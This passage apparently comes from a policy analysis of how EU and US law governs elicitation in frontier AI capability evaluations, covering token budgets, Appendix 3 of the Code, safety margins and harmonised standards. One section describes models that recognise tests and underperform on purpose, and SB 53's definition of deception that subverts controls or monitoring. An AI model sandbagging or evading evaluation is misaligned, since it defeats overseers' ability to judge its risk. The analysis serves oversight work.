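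The memo also recommends that the AI Office keep a register of current state-of-the-art measures, with restricted access to sensitive details. Dated entries would make disputes much easier to resolve. In the invented case, both sides could check whether the register listed fine-tuning on the day of the test. But providers might do only what the register lists, so if it were updated slowly, the duty would slip back towards accepted practice. Keeping it current would take skilled staff. When the Code came out in July 2025, its chairs warned that nobody at the AI Office had the job of tracking the frontier of AI development.

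### Disputed and secret methods

Experts often disagree about how to measure an ability. Some might test a model's knowledge of biological weapons with written questions, while others might compare how well novices do with and without the model's help. The Code lists both kinds of test as examples. Providers can adopt either and independent teams can reproduce either, so availability and verifiability do not help to choose between them, and a reproducible score can still measure the wrong thing. Eder and colleagues would let the scientific panel give an opinion on such disputes, but often it will be sensible to accept that both methods are at the forefront and require a provider to defend its choice. The duty would still exclude some tests, because experts who disagree about which of two demanding tests is better can still agree that a test with simple prompts and no tools is worse than both.

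Secret methods are harder to deal with, such as a powerful elicitation technique that a developer has found but not published. If accessibility matters here as it does in product liability, the developer's competitors are not at fault for failing to use the technique. The developer could argue that a technique only it knows is not yet part of the state of the art. But "appropriate" measures can include methods beyond the state of the art, so the AI Office could still ask a signatory why it did not use its best method.

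The memo would accept partial disclosure where sharing a method raises security concerns or might make the method less effective. This is reasonable, because detailed instructions for bringing out a model's knowledge of weapons would also help someone who wanted to misuse it. But competitors cannot adopt a method, and outsiders cannot reproduce its results, from a partial description. Restricted access to the register would let trusted experts check the method, though it might not help competitors use it. Developers also have a reason not to submit a better test, since doing so raises the minimum they must meet, unless they have already paid for the method and want their rivals to face the same expense.

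### How much a better test may cost

Suppose the developer in the invented case could have tested its model in four ways:

| Method | Cost | Tasks solved out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A | €100,000 | 35 |
| B | €1 million | 41 |
| C | €2 million | 38 |
| D | €10 million | 42 |

C fails the memo's proportionality criterion because it costs more than B and finds less. A, B and D pass because each is the cheapest way to get its result. The criterion gives no basis for choosing among these three, although Eder and colleagues would apply the precautionary principle and accept higher costs where risks are uncertain or elevated.

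The right choice also depends on the decision the test informs. With the developer's danger threshold of 30, method A already shows that the model exceeds it, and spending €9.9 million more on D would not change that result. If the threshold were 40, A would be falsely reassuring, and B would be worth its price. The developer cannot know the scores in advance, but it can start with the cheap method and move to a better one if the score stays below the threshold.

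It is unclear whether the law lets a provider make such calculations, because Article 55 does not mention cost. The history of medical devices suggests that this omission can cause problems. EU law required manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible", and the Commission insisted that this ruled out economic considerations. Fraser and Bello y Villarino report that the bodies certifying devices then complained that it was unclear where risk reduction could stop, and that one consultancy advised companies to put their economic analysis in a separate document. They conclude that the law should let companies weigh costs openly, so that others can examine the reasoning.

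The Code ties the degree of scrutiny to the size of the risk and allows simplified compliance for smaller companies, but it does not give large providers a general defence based on expense. A large signatory could therefore defend a cheaper test by showing that the risk was low, but it would find little support in the text for arguing only that a better test cost too much.

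## How much effort the law requires in bringing out a model's abilities

Whether a better test is worth paying for depends on how much it raises the score. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reports that spending a few extra dollars per attempt can raise scores on cyberattack tasks substantially. An appendix to the EU's Code covers how much effort a developer must put into bringing out a model's abilities, while the American statutes leave that decision to the developer.

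### How far effort moves a score

Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens (words or parts of words) a model may process in one attempt at a task. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests in which AISI and the security company Irregular raised their caps far above the usual level. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and gave the models a tool that condensed their earlier work to help them keep track of it. For about 8 percent of the tasks, the models succeeded only after the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the cap added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI could not tell how much of the gain came from the tool and how much from the models themselves, and it had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely.

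These long attempts cost about $10 each on average, and all cost less than $60, so running 100 tasks five times each would cost about $5,000 in computing. For a company with yearly revenue above $500 million, expense is a weak excuse for a low cap on tests like these.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the effect in human working time. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes 80 percent of the time, judged by how long a skilled person would take. One recent model's horizon on cyber tasks rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. For the newest models, AISI estimates a rise from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is less certain because the longest task in AISI's set takes a person only 12 hours.

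Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low token limit cuts off the hardest ones first. The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, would take an expert an estimated 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

Extra computing time does not always help. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI with larger computing budgets on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. Each model tried each task ten times, and in half the attempts the researchers told it whether its answers were right.

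| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (work on a command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
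| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 tasks. Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little, partly because evaluators already run them with large budgets. On HealthBench, a budget about 600 times larger barely raised scores.

The scoring was generous, since a model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt and the researchers counted its best one. This is a fair measure of how useful the model would be to a hacker, who can see whether an attack worked, but it overstates how useful the model would be to someone who cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one.

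Fine-tuning can have large effects too. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning sharply raised the scores of four open models on hazardous chemistry tasks.

### What Appendix 3 of the Code requires

Appendix 3 of the EU AI Office's Code applies to the full risk assessment that a signatory must complete before putting a model on the market. Lighter checks during development, such as automated tests at set points in training, do not have to follow it.

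The appendix first requires "high scientific and technical rigour", which the glossary divides into internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result is as accurate as science allows in the test setting, with no flaw in the method that could undermine it. A signatory could show this by using large enough samples, keeping test questions out of the training data, rerunning the test with stronger prompts, or reading records of what the model did. External validity means that the result is a usable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. The suggested evidence is a record of the test environment, how varied it is and how it differs from the real world. Reproducibility means that other people get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. All the suggested evidence is optional, so a signatory that skips one item is not automatically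 in breach.

The developer in the invented case would do well on reproducibility, since anyone who repeated its simple prompts would also get about 12 out of 100. Its weak point is external validity, because real attackers use tools. A test can also overstate a model's abilities. AISI warns that its own simulated networks lack some security features of real ones, which makes them easier targets.

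On elicitation, signatories must use "at least state-of-the-art techniques" that minimise two risks. One is under-elicitation, and the other is that the model deceives its testers. The appendix suggests adjusting computing time, tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model work through a task in steps), as well as fine-tuning the model and improving the prompts. It then sets two minimums:

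- **Misuse:** evaluators must match the elicitation abilities of the people who would misuse the model in the risk scenario.
- **Expected use:** evaluators must match the scaffolding and tools the model is likely to have. This covers products that the signatory is only considering, and known uses of similar models unless the signatory can rule out a similar use of its own.

The minimum on misuse adds to the requirement for state-of-the-art techniques because the word "match" makes the attackers' resources relevant as well as their methods. State-of-the-art techniques should already beat most criminals, but a team can use the best technique and still give the model too little computing time.

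The people who run the tests must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. The appendix gives three indicative qualifications, any one of which is enough: a relevant PhD, recognised publications or equivalent experience; having designed a published evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used; or three years of work in a relevant field. These teams need adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its internal activity, its written reasoning (the "chain of thought") and the version with the fewest safety restrictions, often called "helpful-only". A helpful-only version makes it easier to tell whether a model cannot do a task or is refusing to do it. Teams must also have enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that might artificially lower the score.

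The appendix gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate amount of time for most risks and methods. The two weeks in the invented case are only ten business days. That could still be acceptable, because the time needed varies: a team reusing a well-tried test might need less than 20 days, and a team building a new one might need more. But the developer would have to explain why ten days were enough.

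The appendix doesn't specify an amount of computing power, but it requires budgets that allow for "sufficiently long model evaluation runs", parallel runs and repeats. AISI's results help clarify what "sufficiently long" means. If a model's score on cyber tasks is still climbing at 50 million tokens, it is hard to call a test that stopped at 2.5 million sufficiently long.

### Outside evaluators and the two exceptions

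Signatories must bring in outside evaluators who do not depend on them financially, operationally or through their management. A signatory may not store or analyse what the evaluators type into the model, or the model's responses, without the evaluators' express permission. This stops the signatory from secretly learning their test questions.

Under one exception, a signatory may go ahead without outsiders if it searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still fails to appoint anyone qualified. It must then count their absence as an added uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. The Code does not specify how much weight this uncertainty should carry, so an unsuccessful search could have little effect on the decision.

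The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference on quick benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. The exception does not apply if the signatory foresees a materially different way for the new model to cause harm, or knows of any other difference that would materially raise the risk.

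A signatory can use any model that was on the market before the Code was published as the reference, if it knows that model well and has no reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable. The signatory could therefore skip outside testing of a new model because it resembles an older one that was never tested under Appendix 3.

Quick benchmarks are also a risky way to compare two generations of models. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra computing time than older ones, so two models with equal scores on a short test may score very differently on a long one. The Code requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors in this comparison, and AISI's finding is a reason for signatories to make that margin wide.

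### What developers report

A signatory's report to the AI Office must explain how it elicited the model's abilities, give all the results relevant to the risk, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. In the invented case, the Office would see the simple prompts in the report.

Public reporting has been patchier. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the Code's requirement with what eight developers disclosed about one model each. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported several techniques, including tools and repeated attempts, although OpenAI did not always say which evaluations it used them in. The institute found no mention of elicitation from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud, though these five may have done more than they disclosed. xAI has signed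 the Code's safety chapter, as Kodama and Chen note, so it must give the AI Office these details for new models even if it doesn't publish them.

### What the American statutes leave unsaid

The section on frameworks in California's SB 53 covers "defining and assessing thresholds" but not elicitation. The law does use the word "elicit" in its definition of a critical safety incident. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which reproduces the statute, one kind of incident is a model using deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must materially increase catastrophic risk and occur outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

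New York briefly came closer to the Code. The first version of the RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required a safety protocol to "describe in detail the testing procedure". The procedure had to examine, among other things, whether the model could "be modified", "be executed with increased computational resources" or "be combined with other software" in ways that would increase the risk of critical harm. These phrases correspond closely to fine-tuning, computing time and tools, so a developer that described only tests with simple prompts would have left out part of what the act required. The act also required developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them.

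The 2026 amendment removed all of this. It replaced the protocol with a framework modelled on California's, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses "elicit" only in the same incident definition as California's. The bill lets the office in charge of the act consider further reporting requirements, so the office could probably make developers disclose their token budgets and elicitation methods. Its power to set a minimum level of effort is more doubtful, because such a rule would have to implement a duty to test well, and the act contains no such duty.

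In both states, a developer can still bind itself through its own framework. For example, a template framework from METR (2025) includes a commitment to state-of-the-art elicitation, and a company that copied that commitment into its framework would have to keep it.

### Can anyone check a match with the attacker?

The duty to match what misuse actors could get out of a model is easier to check once someone describes the attacker, because nobody can look up what a criminal group would achieve. The Code includes such a description in another context, the protection of models against theft. The attacker there is a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, working for several months with a budget of up to €1 million.

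If such a group spent its whole budget on attempts at about $10 each, it could make roughly 100,000 of them, and it might need only one success. A model that succeeds 1 percent of the time has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts, which would cost about $1,000. A model with an average score of 1 out of 100 would therefore look harmless but be a serious threat in this group's hands. Evaluators who want to reflect what the group could do should report both the average and the chance of at least one success over many attempts.

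A test team with 20 business days cannot reproduce months of work by ten professionals. But it has advantages that most attackers lack, such as a helpful-only version of the model and a view of the model's internal activity. The sensible reading of "match" is that evaluators should bring out as much of the model's ability as the attackers would, even if they use different methods.

The AI Office can check much of this from the signatory's documents by comparing the tokens per attempt, number of attempts, tools and fine-tuning with those available to the attacker in the scenario. It cannot easily check ingenuity, because a clever attacker may find a trick that no evaluator thought of. The signatory also writes the scenario and can make the duty easier to meet by assuming a weak attacker, so the Office would do better to examine the choice of attacker first. Some risks, such as a model escaping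 human control on its own, involve no attacker. For these risks, the duty to match misuse actors adds nothing, and the effort required depends on the other elicitation requirements.

### Models that recognise a test

More computing time may not help if the model underperforms when tested. Some models can detect that they are being tested, and may then behave better, or perform worse, than in ordinary use. The Code's glossary classes it as deception when a model detects an evaluation and underperforms or otherwise undermines oversight.

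Suppose a model could solve 41 of the 100 cyber tasks, but recognises the test 70 percent of the time and fails on purpose whenever it does. It would score about 12, the same as the model given only simple prompts in the invented case. To tell the two apart, evaluators need evidence beyond the score, such as the model's written reasoning, its internal activity, or a comparison of its behaviour in different settings. This is one reason the Code's rules on access matter.

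Written reasoning is useful only if it reflects what causes the model's behaviour. For example, a model may recognise that it is being tested without mentioning it. The glossary therefore refers to reasoning traces that are "representative" of the model's inner workings.

The Code requires signatories to "minimise" the risk of deception, which is a duty of effort. It could hardly require more, because no test can prove that a model is not hiding an ability. But if evaluators have strong signs that a model recognised the test, a low score is no longer good evidence of safety. A signatory that relied on that score to release the model would struggle to show external validity, even if its testers had used the best methods available.

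Under SB 53, a model that deliberately fails a hacking test might cause a reportable incident. The law exempts evaluations designed to elicit deceptive behaviour, but this exemption may not apply to a hacking test, which is designed to elicit hacking. The state would still have to show that the test counts as one of the developer's "controls or monitoring" and that the deception demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk.

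### What a safety margin adds

When signatories to the Code decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin that allows for abilities the evaluation did not bring out (under-elicitation), later improvements in the model, and attackers getting around safeguards. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but gives no number.

In the invented case, a margin of 10 points would lower the danger threshold from 30 to 20, and the model's score of 12 would still pass. The Code also mentions the historical accuracy of similar assessments, which could be used to set a better margin. If outside teams had typically tripled the developer's earlier scores, the developer should read its 12 as a possible 36 and treat the model as dangerous. This method makes weak testing less attractive, because a developer with a poor record has to use a wider margin. It fails when the score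 is zero, because tripling zero still gives zero. The developer then has to try harder to bring out the ability or find an easier task that shows how close the model is to having it.

### When more effort stops being proportionate

When a model scores below the threshold, the best sign that the developer can stop testing is that the score is no longer rising. McFadyen and colleagues take the gain between half the maximum token budget and the full budget, and divide it by log₁₀(2), or about 0.3, to get the growth per tenfold increase in tokens. They call growth of less than 1 point weak. Suppose the threshold is 30, and a model scores 27 with 25 million tokens and 28 with 50 million. Its score is growing by about 3.3 points per tenfold increase, so it might reach 31 with 500 million tokens, and stopping at 28 would be hard to defend. On AISI's set of short cyber tasks, all ten models the researchers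 examined were still growing by more than 1 point per tenfold increase at 50 million tokens.

AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which would mark the point at which extra computing no longer lets a model solve harder tasks. The AI Office could use such a budget to judge whether a test was long enough. But a model that gains nothing from extra computing might still score higher with better tools or fine-tuning. A score can also stop rising because the tasks are too easy. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's set with only 2.5 million tokens. Evaluators would learn almost nothing from a larger budget on those tasks, and the money would be better spent on harder ones.

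Irregular proposes another measure, the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Suppose 100 attempts at $2 each bring 2 successes, 100 at $10 bring 25, and 100 at $40 bring 30. The cost per success is then $100, $40 and about $133. AISI suggests that evaluators look for the budget with the lowest cost per success, here $10 per attempt, to avoid overspending. That is a reasonable way to plan research, but a poor legal standard for when evaluators may stop raising the budget in tests for catastrophic risks. An attacker with €1 million would be willing to pay $133 for a success, and in this example only the largest budget reaches the threshold of 30. For misuse, a more defensible spending limit is what the attacker in the scenario could afford.

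That limit will change as computing gets cheaper. Even after release, a signatory to the Code must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds, for example because evaluation methods have materially improved or the model now runs with more computing. For its most capable models, it must generally send an update at least every six months. In the invented case, the developer would have to reassess the model once it learned of the outside team's result of 41, even if its own test had been adequate at the time.

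## European harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

Since 1985, under a policy called the New Approach, EU legislators have limited most product laws to "essential requirements", the results a product must achieve. They leave technical details, such as how long a test should run, to committees of engineers at standards bodies. For example, the law requires that toys for children under three have no parts small enough to swallow or inhale, and a technical standard describes the cylinder that testers use to decide whether a part is too small.

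Under the AI Act, too, a company that follows the right technical standard gets considerable legal protection. Such a standard could in principle specify how much elicitation an evaluation needs, but the European Commission has so far requested standards only for high-risk AI systems, not for evaluating systemic-risk models.

### From a request to the Official Journal

The Commission first sends a request to one or more of Europe's recognised standards bodies, which may refuse it. For AI it chose CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee on AI, JTC 21, dates from June 2021. The *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) lists ten topics, including risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where applicable, the standards must include testing procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria" for judging compliance.

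Experts join JTC 21 through their national standards bodies. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that drafters use "shall" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation and "may" for a permission. If a clause said that evaluators "should" fine-tune a model, they would be free to skip the fine-tuning. Each standard has an Annex Z, which matches the standard's clauses to the articles of the law and lists the relevant requirements that the standard does not cover. The draft then goes out for public comment, a stage called the enquiry, and the national bodies normally hold a formal vote.

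European Commission officials attend the meetings but do not draft or vote. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that seven of its officials are registered as observers, and that about a dozen reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. They found problems with the level of technical detail and how the standards fitted together. The Commission reviews each finished standard against a checklist: tests should be reproducible, the wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and the requirements should concern the product, not the company's competence or resources.

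The last criterion would be awkward for model evaluations, because much of Appendix 3 of the Code concerns the evaluators' qualifications, time and computing budget. But it cannot be an absolute bar, since the first AI standard to pass the review concerns how a company organises its work.

If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. Until then, following the standard brings no special legal protection.

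### What a company gains

Under Article 40(1) (reproduced in Mishcon's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*), the law presumes that a high-risk system or general-purpose model complies with the Act if it conforms to a cited standard, "to the extent that those standards cover" the duties in question. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this presumption shifts the burden to public authorities to disprove compliance.

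Harmonised standards are voluntary. A company can comply with the Act using its own method, but it has to defend that method itself, while a competitor that follows a harmonised standard can point to one the Commission has already examined. The presumption probably matters most for what a regulator has to prove, since a regulator that wants to fine a company generally has to make its case anyway. If the company followed a cited standard, the regulator may have to argue that a method the Commission approved was not good enough, rather than only that the company's own method was poor.

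Suppose the Commission had cited a standard for cyber evaluations that required tools and 10 million tokens per attempt, but not fine-tuning. The developer in the invented case follows it, and its model solves 25 of the 100 tasks, below the danger threshold of 30. An outside team then fine-tunes the model, and it solves 41. If Annex Z listed elicitation as fully covered by the standard, the AI Office would have to prove that Article 55 also required fine-tuning. If the annex listed fine-tuning as a gap, the presumption would not cover it, and the developer would have to justify leaving it out.

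The score of 41 would not rebut the presumption by itself, because Article 55 concerns the quality of the test, and a good test can still miss something. The AI Office would have an easier case if it could show that the developer departed from the standard, for instance by cutting attempts off at 5 million tokens.

A standard can also lose its status. If a member state or the European Parliament thinks a cited standard does not entirely satisfy the law's requirements, it can file a formal objection. The Commission then decides whether to keep the reference, restrict it or withdraw it.

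### One citation in more than three years

The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, before the Act became law, and they missed the April 2025 deadline. In June 2025 the Commission issued a new request to match the final Act and gave them about ten weeks, until 31 August. *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025, updated October 2026) reports that they missed that deadline too. The JRC, the Commission's in-house research centre, had attributed earlier delays to the difficulty of agreeing which documents to write and what each should cover.

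CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the exceptional steps the two bodies took in October 2025. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the enquiry on a draft went well, the national bodies could skip the formal vote, and JTC 21 would deal with any comments in the next version. This saves time, but the first version of a standard could contain faults that commenters have already pointed out.

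CEN and CENELEC adopted the first standard, EN 18286:2026, on 12 July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), the Commission cited it on 14 October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. A week later, European Parliament Research still listed the rest as under development.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* explains that the standard covers quality management, meaning how a provider of high-risk systems organises governance, documentation and control of a system over its lifetime. The standard supports Article 17 of the Act. The Commission had already rejected an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for this purpose, partly because its concept of risk differed from the Act's. A quality management standard can help show that a company has proper testing procedures, but it does not determine whether a particular test was good.

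Even the effect of this one citation is open to argument. In Mishcon's text, Article 40(1) ties the presumption for high-risk systems to the requirements in Section 2 of the relevant chapter, but Article 17 is in Section 3. The preamble to the Digital Omnibus refers more broadly to standards that give a presumption for the Act's "requirements or obligations", which gives some support to the view that the presumption also covers Article 17.

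The draft on risk management, prEN 18228, is more relevant to testing. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the version sent out for enquiry in May, includes a chapter on test plans, testing in real-world conditions and the reporting of results. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Unless the final version changes this, a provider could fully comply with the standard and still choose its own threshold, much as signatories to the Code do.

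The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, had warned of this kind of gap. It found that lawmakers expected technical standards to clarify the Act's requirements, but that the standards were unlikely to resolve the difficult legal and political questions behind them. One of those questions is how much risk the public should have to accept, which a committee of technical experts has no special authority to decide.

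### How the delay changed the law

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. According to the preamble, they did so because standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready in time, which would have made compliance much more expensive.

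The new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply whether or not the standards are ready. The current request to CEN and CENELEC expires on 28 February 2027, and the Commission may have to extend it if the remaining drafts are delayed again. The Omnibus also adds to the committees' work, because the Commission must now request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and other product safety laws together.

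Providers of systemic-risk models got no such postponement, although they had no harmonised standard either. This may be because there are only a few of them, most with large legal and technical teams, while the high-risk rules cover many small companies. Providers of systemic-risk models also had the Code to guide them.

This history also counts against the stricter reading of "standardised" in Article 55. If Article 55 required a test adopted by a European standards body, providers would have had a duty since August 2025 that nobody could fulfil.

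### Why systemic-risk models have no standard

As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standard for general-purpose models. MLex's *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reported in January that the Commission had chosen to test the Code first. Under Article 40(2), as reproduced in DATUREX's *Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, the Commission must request standards for the high-risk requirements "without undue delay", but standards for other duties only "as applicable", which gives it some room to wait.

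Waiting for a standard disadvantages providers, because none can currently claim a presumption of conformity for its model evaluations. The Omnibus's preamble confirms that codes of practice do not grant one. But a hurried standard could do more damage. If a standardisation request for systemic-risk models reused the Commission's definition of "state of the art" as accepted good practice, the resulting standard might require less than Article 55 does. A provider could then run a weaker test than the Act requires and still benefit from the presumption.

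The Act also has a fallback for when standards fail to appear. Under the European Commission's *Article 41*, the Commission may adopt "common specifications" of its own, for general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems. It must first have requested a standard, and the request must have failed in one of four ways:

- no standards body accepted it;
- the standards missed the deadline;
- they did not comply with the request;
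- they did not sufficiently address concerns about fundamental rights.

In addition, the Official Journal must contain no reference to a standard covering the same duties, and the Commission must not expect to publish such a reference within a reasonable period. The Commission must also consult the Act's advisory forum and put the draft through a procedure that involves a committee of member states.

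The Commission has not met the first condition for systemic-risk models, because it has never requested standards for them. Before writing its own specifications for evaluations, it would have to ask the standards bodies and wait for them to refuse or fail. That need not take years, since its 2025 request, which covered other standards, set a deadline only ten weeks away.

For most high-risk requirements, the missed deadlines meet the first condition, but it is doubtful that the second is met while CEN and CENELEC are still drafting the standards. The Commission replied to the Ombudsman that it had no plans for common specifications at that stage. It could issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate.

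| | Harmonised standard | Common specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | CEN and CENELEC | The Commission |
| Effect of following it | Presumption of conformity | Presumption of conformity |
| A provider that uses another method | Has to show compliance in its own way | Has to justify that its method is at least equivalent |
| What happens later | The Commission can restrict or withdraw the reference | The Commission must repeal the parts that a newly cited standard covers |
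| Systemic-risk models, as of October 2026 | No request made | Unavailable until a request fails |

Common specifications put more pressure on a company that wants to use its own method, because it has to justify that method by comparison with the Commission's. For model evaluations, this could discourage a provider from using a better but unusual test, unless the AI Office made such comparisons easy.

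### Whether AI testing is ready for standards

A technical standard needs methods that different people can apply with consistent results, and critics doubt that AI testing has them yet. Bisconti and Galisai accept much of this criticism. A model can give different answers to the same question, and small changes in the test data can sharply lower its score. Companies also update their models after testing them. Researchers cannot explain how many AI systems work internally well enough to prove that the systems are safe, so the evidence must come largely from tests.

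Their reply first redefines reproducibility so that two laboratories need not get identical outputs from a model, as long as the property they measure stays stable when conditions vary in controlled ways. A standard could require testers to fix the software versions and random seeds for a first measurement, then change the conditions to resemble ordinary use and report how much the score changes, with confidence intervals.

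This could catch some of the weak testing in the invented case. Suppose the developer had repeated its test five times with the same simple prompts, and the model had solved 11, 12, 12, 12 and 13 tasks. The result would count as stable under a standard that required only repetition. But Bisconti and Galisai also suggest varying the prompts and adding simple tools. If the score then jumped to 25, the developer would have to report that its result depended heavily on how it had run the test. Their examples of such variations don't include fine-tuning, which drafters would need to add for models that an attacker might be able to modify.

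The second part of the reply is harder to apply to systemic-risk models. Bisconti and Galisai propose that general standards describe the methods and that separate documents set the thresholds for each sector. A document for medical AI, for example, could draw on existing ways of assessing health technology. Nobody has comparable experience with AI-assisted biological attacks, so a committee writing a document on such attacks would have much less to base a threshold on.

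The paper also proposes assurance cases, which are structured arguments linking each claim about a system to the evidence for it. The provider would update the argument whenever it retrained the model or the conditions of use changed. An assurance case would make the provider's reasoning easier to inspect, but someone would still have to judge whether that reasoning was sound. The paper reports no trial in which independent laboratories applied such a protocol and compared their results.

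The objection is therefore strong against a standard that fixes particular tasks or passing scores, but weaker against one that governs how evaluators run and report a test. A standard that had set a limit of 2.5 million tokens would look badly outdated after AISI's results with 50 million. Drafters could instead require evaluators to keep raising the limit until the score levels off, and could define "levels off" fairly precisely using McFadyen and colleagues' measure of weak growth. Choosing the right tasks and tools would still take judgement, which fits poorly with a checklist meant to leave no room for arbitrary choices.

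### Who writes the standards

A harmonised standard can protect a company from a regulator, so it matters who sits on the committee that writes it. In July 2025, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The group argued that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, have consultants name their clients, and release minutes and working documents.

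In its reply, the European Commission said it had no official statistics on whom the experts represented. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and the code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's affiliations without consent. The Commission cited a questionnaire launched in March 2025, according to which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. It also defended industry's central role, saying that the work requires technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards.

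The questionnaire only partly addresses the complaint. A consultant could count as independent while working for a technology company, which is why the campaigners wanted consultants to name their clients. A headcount also gives little indication of who has time to draft text. The EU gives ANEC, which represents consumers, an average of about €1.37 million a year for all its standards work, of which AI is only a part, and the European Trade Union Confederation gets about €366,000. However, Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management and quality management.

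The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). Two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026) announced that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho had nevertheless asked the Commission for improvements. Court rulings give the public some rights to see harmonised standards, but the Commission maintains that these rights do not extend to drafts or minutes.

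This problem would be worse for a committee on systemic-risk models, because much of the expertise in testing frontier models is inside the few companies that build them. The committee would probably need those companies' staff to help write the standard for judging their employers' tests. Publishing affiliations, together with the minutes, would let the AI Office see whether these employees had argued for a lower token limit or for making fine-tuning optional, but it would not remove the conflict of interest.

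## Legal limits on turning private technical standards into law

Company employees on a standards committee can shape the law only if a public authority gives the committee's documents legal effect. The AI Act does this indirectly, through the presumption of conformity. A legislature can also make a standard binding by incorporating it by reference. The law then names the document without reproducing its text, so anyone who wants to know what the law requires must find a copy.

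A law can refer to one dated edition of a standard (a fixed reference) or to whatever edition is current (a moving reference). Fixed references go out of date. A recent American lawsuit concerned ten steel and aluminium standards written by ASTM, a private organisation. The 2018 International Building Code incorporates them, which made them law in Philadelphia and other places that adopted the code. ASTM has since updated nine of the ten, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Am. Soc'y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026). Builders working under the 2018 code must still follow the old versions. That may be tolerable for steel, but an AI testing standard from 2018 would be useless for judging today's models.

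A moving reference avoids the delay, because the legal duty changes as soon as the committee publishes a new edition. But the legislature has then approved a text it has never seen, and companies may get little warning. Suppose the developer in the invented case starts its two-week test under an edition that allows 2.5 million tokens per attempt. If a new edition published in the second week requires 50 million, the test could become inadequate before it is finished. A transition period would give companies notice, but the committee would still be deciding what the law requires.

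### When a private standard becomes EU law

In *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14, 2016), the Court of Justice held that it could interpret a European harmonised standard because the standard was part of EU law, although a private body had written it. The Commission had requested the standard, supervised the work and published the reference, and publication gave the standard legal effects. The case began when an Irish builder sued the supplier of crushed stone containing pyrite, a mineral that swelled and damaged a youth centre in Dublin. The contract required the stone to meet an Irish standard based on the European one.

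The Court also held that the presumption attached to the standard did not bind the Irish court when it decided whether the stone was good enough for the buyer. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that followed a cited testing standard could still lose a contract dispute with a customer.

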